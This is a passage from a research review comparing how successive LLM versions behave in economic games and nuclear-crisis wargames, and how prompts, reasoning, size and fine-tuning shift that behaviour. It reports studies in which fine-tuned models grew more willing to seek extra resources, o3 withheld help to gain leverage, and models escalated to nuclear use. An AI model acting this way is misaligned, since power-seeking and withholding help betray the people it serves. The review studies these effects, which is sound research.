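Polachek and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game with an extra sentence near the end of the prompt that repeated the instruction to respond as a human. Their fitted models imply that this raised GPT-4's average offer to about 37% and left GPT-5's almost unchanged at about 46%. With the extra sentence, OpenAI's models still move toward an even split, but the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shrinks from more than 20 percentage points to about 9. The rise across Google's models is about the same with or without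 the sentence.

The study includes no successive Anthropic models, but it includes two tiers of one generation, if the API names are right. In the dictator game, Opus 4.5 gave away 4% and Sonnet 4.5 gave away 39%, about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The extra sentence reversed their order in the ultimatum game. Sonnet offered more than Opus without it, but when it was included, Sonnet offered exactly 30% every time and Opus offered about 39%. Anthropic's training evidently did not give the two models a common standard of fairness that shows up in this test.

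### The lowest acceptable offer

In the ultimatum game, only the responder's side shows what a model would give up to punish an unfair division. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested both sides with six models and stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The short prompts contained no advice. The proposer prompt described the rules and asked how much the model would offer and why. The responder prompt asked for the lowest share worth accepting. Each model sometimes played for itself and sometimes advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI model.

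Two of the six models come from the same family. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, offered 67.9% on average as proposer and set a minimum of 36.3% as responder. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, offered 44.1% and set a minimum of 10.0%. The later version was closer to an even split as proposer and to payoff maximization as responder, but it is also about 23 times as large, and the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of generation.

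Even the direction of the change depends on whose money is at stake. For $10 and an AI responder, one of Araujo and Uhlig's fitted models puts the offers at:

| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 20% |

Llama 3.3 was more generous than the other model when it played for itself but far less generous when it advised someone else. Most game experiments measure how generous a model is when it plays for itself, but a company that used a model to negotiate would care about how generous it is when it advises someone else.

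GPT-5 Mini, which Araujo and Uhlig also tested, offered only 7.5%. This is hard to compare with the 45% that GPT-5 offered in the rupee games, because the two studies used different model tiers, stakes and prompts. The rupee prompt recommended a minimal offer, which should have lowered GPT-5's figure, but it also told the model to respond as a human, which could have raised it.

As a responder, GPT-5 Mini would accept as little as 0.2%. Earlier OpenAI models also had low thresholds. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's 2024 checkpoint was closer to accepting any offer than its 2023 checkpoint, and in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) a GPT model accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. Because three different protocols gave similar results, a low threshold is the best candidate for a lasting fairness disposition in OpenAI's models. But it isn't clearly specific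 to OpenAI, since every model in the 2025 study except DeepSeek's accepted less than people do.

GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's newer small models, is an exception. A later revision of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to both players and tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 Nano reached agreement in only 30% of games in some pairings, while the other three models reached agreement in at least 80% of games in nearly every pairing. Since the prompt assigned the beliefs, the result may reflect how a small model plays a role more than its own standard of fairness.

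When the prompt assigned it a greedy belief, Claude Opus 4.8 still proposed an even split to fair and greedy responders, but it kept 89 to 90% when the responder was selfless. Opus 4.5 had offered 20% in the rupee games, where the prompt assigned no such belief, so the two results don't show whether Anthropic's Opus models became fairer. The difference in prompts could matter, because *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that the system prompt significantly affected how models divided money in the dictator game.

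### Wargames from 2024 onward

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) set the pattern for research on aggression. In each simulation, a single model played the leaders of eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral scenario. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and all five escalated.

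Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base is unusually informative because both models come from the same company, but GPT-4-Base was not trained on human feedback. GPT-4-Base escalated more than any other model in the study, which suggests that post-training reduced aggression. However, base models are also worse at following instructions, which may explain some of its violent choices.

Escalation scores in this wargame are sensitive to temperature and prompt wording. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt its neutral scenario with a single small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96. With the temperature kept at 1, asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate reduced the score by 57%, to 2.76, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about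 1,800.

If a new version scored half as high as the old one, a reader would have to rule out differences in temperature and wording before crediting the developer. Even in the original results, Llama 2's score isn't directly comparable with the rest, because Rivera and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.5 and the other models at 1.

Studies that build on the 2024 wargame have rarely kept its design unchanged. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) changed the descriptions of the nations, the scenarios, the available actions and the models. Readers can therefore use its results to compare the models it tested with each other, but not to determine whether those models escalate more than GPT-4 or Claude 2.0 did.

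In 2025, Xu and colleagues ran a broader test that put several OpenAI models through the same simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the test covered 12 models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices such as nuclear strikes. This is evidence against the idea that newer OpenAI models would become restrained simply by thinking longer, but it doesn't show whether they became more or less aggressive.

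### Nuclear crises with 2025 and 2026 models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a much more elaborate simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, some against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to strategic nuclear war, at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to imitate an accident.

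The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached three of Payne's thresholds.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Strategic nuclear threat (850) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war, since GPT-5.2 reached it only through accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Because this was true of all three companies' models, we can't use it to distinguish one developer's training from another's.

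GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 to 900. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a researcher who tested GPT-5.2 without a deadline and its successor with one could easily mistake the effect of the scenario for a dangerous change in training.

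Payne notes "striking parallels" between these models and an earlier generation that played prisoner's dilemma tournaments in a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros. In that study, Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were highly cooperative and Anthropic's was flexible. Profiles that lasted across versions and games would be good evidence for developer traits, but the parallel rests on descriptions of play rather than a common measure. GPT-5.2 also resembles the cooperative OpenAI models only when it faces no deadline, and Google's supposed ruthlessness fits poorly with the rise in cooperation that Affonso found across Gemini Flash models.

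Payne's numbers can't be paired with another study's to compare versions, as a large benchmark shows. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a response in single multiple-choice questions. In 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

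The whole difference between that zero and Payne's 86% for Claude Sonnet 4 could come from the change of test rather than the change of Claude version. GPT-5.2, which both studies tested, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its benchmark answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, and the pressure built up from turn to turn.

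An earlier multiple-choice study led by Jensen, as Elbaum and Panter describe it, is a slightly better match. In that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated far less than Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again among the less forceful models in crises in the 2026 benchmark, so Anthropic's Sonnet models may have stayed comparatively restrained in this format across generations. But the scenarios and competing models changed, and Jensen's team raised the temperature from 0 to 1, so only the rough ranking is worth comparing.

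The benchmark also shows that a proper comparison would need a lot of repetition. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Asking an old and a new version each question once would therefore show many apparent changes even if the two were identical. Averages over all the scenarios are more reliable, and they distinguished 27 of the 28 pairs of models. But the averages depend on which country the model advises. Across all eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

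Newer Claude models also differ by tier in a military test. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5. The samples are small, but the difference for Sonnet is far too large to be chance. If Anthropic's training produced this pattern, it did so in Sonnet but not in Opus, though both belong to the same generation.

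The cause of escalation is still an open question, even for people who run wargames with AI players. After a wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players, League and Dawson (2026) wrote in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows what causes escalation and that researchers should find out.

### Whether the three dispositions move together

In some games, aggression and non-cooperation are the same thing. In Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, players choose in each period to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini went to war in 65% of games of unknown length. When the prompt specified exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, as backward induction predicts. A new version that defected more often would automatically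 count as more aggressive, so researchers can't use this game to test whether the two dispositions are linked.

Low aggression and willingness to cooperate often don't go together in tests that measure both. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was restrained in crises but declined arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing no escalation (58% of answers), but it also had the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%) and turned down 69% of arms-control agreements. Declining an agreement was not necessarily hostile, since the models had only two options. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" in a small follow-up, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

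Cooperation and aggression aren't consistently related across studies either. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated relentlessly in Payne's simulation, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's games. Affonso also found that models' cooperation rates were unrelated to how much they demanded in bargaining. But these results compare models at one time, so two dispositions that are unrelated across companies could still change together whenever one company revises its training.

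The evidence on changes between versions is thin and mixed. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, offers rose by 11 points in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, but fell by 15 points in the dictator game, where the other player can't. Cooperation in the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues fell only in the last round. Google's models became more generous in both the ultimatum and dictator games between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Its Flash models became more cooperative over a partly overlapping period, but Flash and Pro are different tiers. There is no matching series of aggression results for either the GPT or the Gemini family.

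The missing experiment would run the same tests, in the same weeks, on several generations of one model tier from each of at least three developers. The tests would need to include ultimatum games in both roles, a dictator game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a crisis simulation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) supplies procedures for running cooperation and punishment games on the same models. Payne's code is public, as are the scenarios and answers from the nuclear benchmark and the script for the rupee games.

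In the crisis simulation, every version should face the same scripted opponent. The models in Payne's tournament played one another, so replacing GPT-5.2 could also change how far Claude escalates. Researchers should run the whole set of tests twice on each snapshot, as a null test, to see how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. The tests should cover several stakes and wordings, both with and without a deadline.

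The researchers could then check whether a version that becomes more cooperative also tends to become fairer and less aggressive, but they would need many versions. The correlation between two sets of changes would have to exceed about 0.63 with ten version-to-version changes, or about 0.44 with twenty, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Few developers still offer that many generations of one tier, so it would be best to test each new model at release and keep the results.

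## Experiments that separate noise, prompts, reasoning and training

So much changes between two generations of a model that comparing them can't show why their play differs. Some experiments have varied only one factor, such as the prompt or the amount of reasoning, which shows how much that factor can affect play.

### Noise

In Kaplan's null test, each unchanged model answered every question twice. Across 40 configurations, the two results on one set of questions typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval should wrongly exclude zero about one time in twenty, and here it did so in 2 of the 40 cases. A researcher whose null test produces many more false positives than that is underestimating the noise.

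The timing of a null test also matters. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. Two runs on the same server would not show this variation, but it could affect a comparison of results from different months.

Results from repeated games are noisier than the number of rounds suggests, because the rounds are not independent. Suppose two players each copy the other's previous move in a ten-round game. If both open with cooperation, they cooperate in all ten rounds, and if both open with defection, they defect in all ten. Each player makes ten moves, but the opening moves determine the rest. Kaplan's test had a milder form of this problem, because each question appeared in six paraphrases that a model tended to answer alike. Kaplan therefore treated each question, rather than each paraphrase, as the independent unit. In a repeated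 game, the equivalent unit is the whole game.

### The number of games needed to detect a ten-point change

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in cooperation between two versions. By Kaplan's rule, a test at the usual 5% significance level has that chance when the true difference is 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance throws off the measured difference. The standard error must therefore be no more than about 3.6 points.

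How many games that takes depends on how much cooperation varies from game to game. Among the models in Affonso's data that cooperated about half the time, the standard deviation of the rate in a single game was 34 to 39 points. With a value of 35, and noise in both versions' results, the calculation is:

games per version = 2 × (2.8 × 35 ÷ 10)² ≈ 192

If the rounds were independent, the rate in a ten-round game would have a standard deviation of only about 16 percentage points, and 39 games per version would seem to be enough. A researcher who treated rounds, rather than games, as independent samples would run about a fifth of the games needed.

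Detecting a five-point change takes about 770 games per version, four times as many as a ten-point change. But part of the 35-point spread comes from mixing different games and opponents. If both versions play the same games against the same opponents, the researcher can compare matching games, and much of that variation cancels out. A correlation of 0.5 between matching results would halve the number of games needed. Cost is not the main obstacle. A game with Claude Opus 4.6 cost Affonso about 15 cents, so 192 games with each of two versions would cost about $59.

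By the same arithmetic, the fall in the published rate from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is about 26 standard errors, so it can't be noise. The rates for Anthropic's larger models barely moved between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but each rate is based on only 71 to 90 games, so their apparent stability is less certain. Kaplan recommends that anyone who finds no change also report how large a change the test could have missed. If the games are treated as independent, the two Opus versions could differ by about 10 points, and so could the two Sonnet versions.

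### Prompt wording

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much a prompt's layout can affect a model's behavior. They told GPT-5.2 to play as a strategic person who wants to maximize their payoff, and presented this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table of labels and values, with the same meaning each time. The model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition, with the payoffs of Affonso's standard version.

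When two copies of GPT-5.2 with the same layout played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible, because defecting against such a partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. The model must therefore have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the paragraph.

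The results for the bullet list also show that repeated play can magnify a small difference. The payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 still cooperated in about 73% of rounds with the opponent that always cooperated. With a copy of itself, it cooperated in at most 24%, probably because each defection led to more defections.

Ye and colleagues also found that describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier moves had a smaller effect, usually less than 10 points. But if their games varied as much as Affonso's, 30 games per condition would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or larger.

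Other models reacted very differently to the same changes in layout. The largest gap in cooperation was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Because sensitivity varies so much, a wording effect can pass for drift even when a researcher gives both versions exactly the same prompt. Suppose an old version is as indifferent to layout as DeepSeek V3.2 and its successor is as sensitive as GPT-5.2. Their cooperation rates might then look like this invented example:

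| Layout of the prompt | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 90% | 90% |
| Bullet list | 89% | 14% |

A researcher who used only the bullet list would report that cooperation had collapsed, while one who used only the paragraph would report no change.

Ye and colleagues compared models from different companies, so their audit doesn't show how often prompt sensitivity changes between versions of one model. It evidently can change, since one extra sentence in the rupee games of Polachek and colleagues raised GPT-4's ultimatum offers by about 14 points but hardly affected GPT-5's. Researchers can guard against being misled by a single wording by giving both versions several wordings and checking whether the difference between versions appears in all of them.

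### System prompts

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt in a dictator game. Each of eight models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, divided $10 between itself and another participant. One system prompt was blank, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts from the chat products of DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Each model answered ten wordings of the task ten times under each system prompt, so that the result would not depend on any single wording.

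The short prompts made little difference to most models. DeepSeek's long prompt made GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's own model markedly more generous, and xAI's did the same to GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini. Anthropic's had little effect on any model. The results for Llama 3 are unclear because the paper lists it both as becoming more generous and as hardly changing.

A provider could therefore make its chat product more generous by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the weights. Researchers who use the API with no system prompt would not notice the change. A company that gives its agent a long system prompt also can't assume that published results from API tests without one apply to that agent.

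Some models reacted to even smaller changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the instructions called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's model stayed close to an even split throughout. Some of the erratic results could be measurement errors, since Einwiller and colleagues had each model convert its own written answers into numbers.

### Reasoning

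In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado first tested the effect of reasoning by making GPT-4o, which normally answered directly, reason before it answered. The model played one round of a four-player public goods game, in which it could contribute all of its 100 points or none.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

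The weights stayed the same, so the procedure must have caused the drop, but it did more than let the model reason. In one example, the last of the five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the game's rules didn't include any instruction to be selfish. Answers with reasoning also had to follow a fixed data format, unlike direct answers. Asking the model to respond again may also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

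Li and Shirado then compared off-the-shelf models with and without reasoning, using 100 trials per game. The table shows the cooperation rate in the two social dilemmas and the average share each model gave away in the dictator game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
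| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Only the Claude results compare one model with itself. In the other rows, the developer had also trained the reasoning model differently. Claude's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 4 points, compared with 79 for the OpenAI pair and 93 for the Google pair. Much of the difference in those pairs may therefore come from how the companies trained their models to reason, rather than from the reasoning the models wrote before each answer.

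In Affonso's repeated games, switching reasoning on also seemed to have a small effect. The cooperation rate fell by 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The samples are large enough to make a true fall of more than about 5 points unlikely for either model. The comparison may understate the effect, though, because models often wrote some visible text with their moves even when the reasoning setting was off. DeepSeek R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%.

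The results may differ partly because Li and Shirado's main comparisons used games played once, whereas repeated games give a model that thinks ahead a reason to cooperate. Reasoning models respond strongly to how a partner plays. In the 20-round games of de Melo and colleagues, the partner's strategy accounted for 95% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation that other factors in the experiment didn't explain. The figure was 86% for Gemini 3 and 69% for GPT-5.2.

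But repetition doesn't always help. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

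| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, but o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose. If reasoning itself made models selfish, one would expect the opposite. The figure for high reasoning comes from a single 15-round game, so the trend is uncertain. Despite the larger contributions, average earnings per round fell from 43.7 tokens at the low setting to 37.0 at the high one, probably because the players punished each other more.

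*The Memory Curse* (2026), a later study of open-weight models, again found large effects, but only in some games. It compared the same models with written reasoning and with instructions to output only an action. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation by 93.1 points in a trust game. It lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 85.2% to 8.0% in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each submit a claim and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so step-by-step reasoning leads both toward the lowest claim.

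These figures come from the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. In simpler games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the more capable models often cooperated in every round with or without reasoning. So a researcher could conclude that reasoning destroys cooperation or that it makes no difference, depending on the game.

In another experiment, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by helping each other, and examined the private reasoning they wrote before acting. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times and deliberately withheld help. Both o3 and GPT-5 Mini began to write in terms of trade, although the task involved no market. GPT-4.1 Mini rarely wrote this way but did poorly because it was bad at the task. The private reasoning helps distinguish unwillingness from incompetence, but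 it doesn't show whether reasoning caused the unwillingness.

Reasoning models can also change how other models play. When Li and Shirado put two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1 in a group for ten rounds, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o's cooperation then fell, o1's rose, and the group ended below 50%. If a company upgrades half of its agents, the half it didn't upgrade could therefore become less cooperative.

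### Size

Comparing tiers within one generation reduces the differences in training, though it doesn't remove them. Overall cooperation rates are hard to compare across tiers because Affonso's larger models faced different opponents. How often a model cooperated right after its partner did depends less on the mix of opponents:

| Generation | Cooperation after the partner cooperated, smaller to larger tier |
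|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Nano 35.0%, Mini 62.9%, full size 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | Nano 2.1%, Mini 10.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku 68.5%, Sonnet 88.7%, Opus 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash 83.6%, Pro 77.5% |

Larger models returned cooperation more often in three of the four generations. In the fourth, Gemini 3, Flash did so slightly more often than Pro. Forgiveness is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, since both cooperated after a defection about 6% of the time.

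A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma*, describes the same pattern in a tournament of more than 100 models. Within a series, models with more parameters defected less. Each model played up to about 200 of the roughly 10,000 games, which should be enough to detect fairly large differences. The post gives no defection rates for individual models, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether any series broke the pattern.

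Companies may train their smaller models differently, for example by having them imitate a larger one, so the gaps between tiers can't be attributed to size alone. But given these gaps, a researcher who compares an old Mini with a new Nano should expect the Nano to cooperate less, even if the developer's aims haven't changed.

### Training

Kaplan provides the clearest test of what training alone can do. It used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan gave copies of each model extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Every copy received the same questions and the same amount of training, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan then compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the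 harmful content from that of extra training.

The tests covered topics unrelated to medicine. The most informative set contained 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. One, for instance, asked whether the model would take more resources or access than its task required. Another AI model scored the answers, counting them as good only if the model declined the extra resources. The table shows the change in the share of good answers, in percentage points. No Llama copies were trained at 25% or 50%.

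| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed almost unaffected with reasoning on until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share rose. On new medical questions, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

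Measurements inside the model agreed with the results with reasoning turned off. Kaplan tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with seeking power. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the pattern had moved 71% of the way to its position after fully harmful training. But these measurements can't identify harm on their own, because training on correct advice had moved the same pattern about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

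A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75% share, when Kaplan let Qwen reason for up to 256 tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), the shift in answers about self-interest shrank from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off early. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence reduced the shift from 22.9 points to about 15. Some of the effect may come from having any text before the answer, but this result is less certain.

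Kaplan found little evidence that Qwen was writing selfish reasoning and then giving a good answer to conceal it. Only 6 of the 349 scored replies from the 75% copy combined bad reasoning with a good answer. One likely explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so training on them mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the effect of the model's original safety training. Reasoning also raised every copy's scores, which left less room for differences, but this can't explain a 30-point gap.

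Training on risky instead of prudent financial advice also lowered the rate of good answers, by 41 points in Llama and by 6 in Qwen with reasoning on, although the Qwen result is marginal. Even training on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points, so a developer could accidentally change a model's disposition while working on something else.

An overall score can hide such a change. In an earlier, smaller run, Kaplan found that good answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points after fully harmful training, while the average over seven kinds of conduct fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

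Researchers can't apply these figures directly to games, because Kaplan asked what a model would do, whereas a game gives it a choice with stated payoffs and often a partner who responds. Reasoning made Qwen's answers less self-interested, but it made GPT-4o and several open models less cooperative in games. The difference may be because safety training rewards a model for turning down extra power, while defection is the textbook answer to a social dilemma.

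Even so, a version test should include more than one reasoning setting. If an update changed a model the way the harmful advice changed Qwen, a customer who tested it only with reasoning on might see nothing unusual until they turned reasoning off to save money.

### Which explanations fit the large shifts between generations

Prompt wording can have an effect large enough to explain even the biggest shifts, as the 76-point effect in GPT-5.2 shows. However, that effect came from describing a payoff-maximizing character, and Affonso's prompts had none. Affonso had planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality but did not do so at scale, so it is still unknown whether the decline among OpenAI's small models would appear with other wordings.

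Switching reasoning on or off explains little of the variation in Affonso's games, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No comparable test exists for GPT-5 Mini or Nano. Affonso's catalogue lists both as non-thinking models, although they are reasoning models, so it is unclear how much they reasoned before each move. Reasoning is also unlikely to have caused the rise in cooperation across Google's Flash models, because in most experiments it lowered cooperation or left it unchanged.

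Size may contribute even within a tier, since two models sold as Mini may not be equally large. Outsiders can't check this unless the developer discloses their sizes.

The remaining factor is training, including the training that teaches a model to reason, and it could produce large shifts in either direction. Kaplan found that training on unrelated material can move a disposition by more than 40 points, but did not test closed models or providers' own updates. Outsiders can already vary the prompts and, on many closed models, the amount of reasoning. To isolate the effect of post-training, a developer would have to run the same games on the weights saved before and after each stage.

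## Published findings that later versions did not reproduce

A published result about how a model plays may not be reproduced for three reasons. The provider may have withdrawn the snapshot, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The model's successor may play differently on the same test. Or a later study may have used a different game or prompt, and readers may mistake the effect of that difference for a change in the model. Only a different result on the same test is evidence that the model's behavior changed between versions, but published comparisons often don't distinguish between the three.

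### Cooperative OpenAI and ruthless Gemini

The best-known claim about how companies' models differ comes from Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from Affonso's standard version. Six began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Gemini model and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, every player played every other. Between phases, strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies, and the others tended to lose them.

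A match could end after any round, with a probability given to the models. In each round, a model received the earlier moves and an instruction to maximize its total score, then wrote out its reasoning and answered C or D. The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, and 12 of its 20 players were language models.

| Models | Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI cooperation | Gemini cooperation |
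|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 80.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| The same, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| The same, with Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 95.7% | 92.5% |

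Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that OpenAI's models were persistently cooperative and that Google's were "strategically ruthless". OpenAI's model did cooperate more in every tournament. But its lead over Google's fell from 18 percentage points in the older pair of models to 2 in the newer pair when matches had a 10% chance of ending, and from 33 points to 10 when they had a 25% chance. For the newer pair, the contrast depends mostly on the one tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending.

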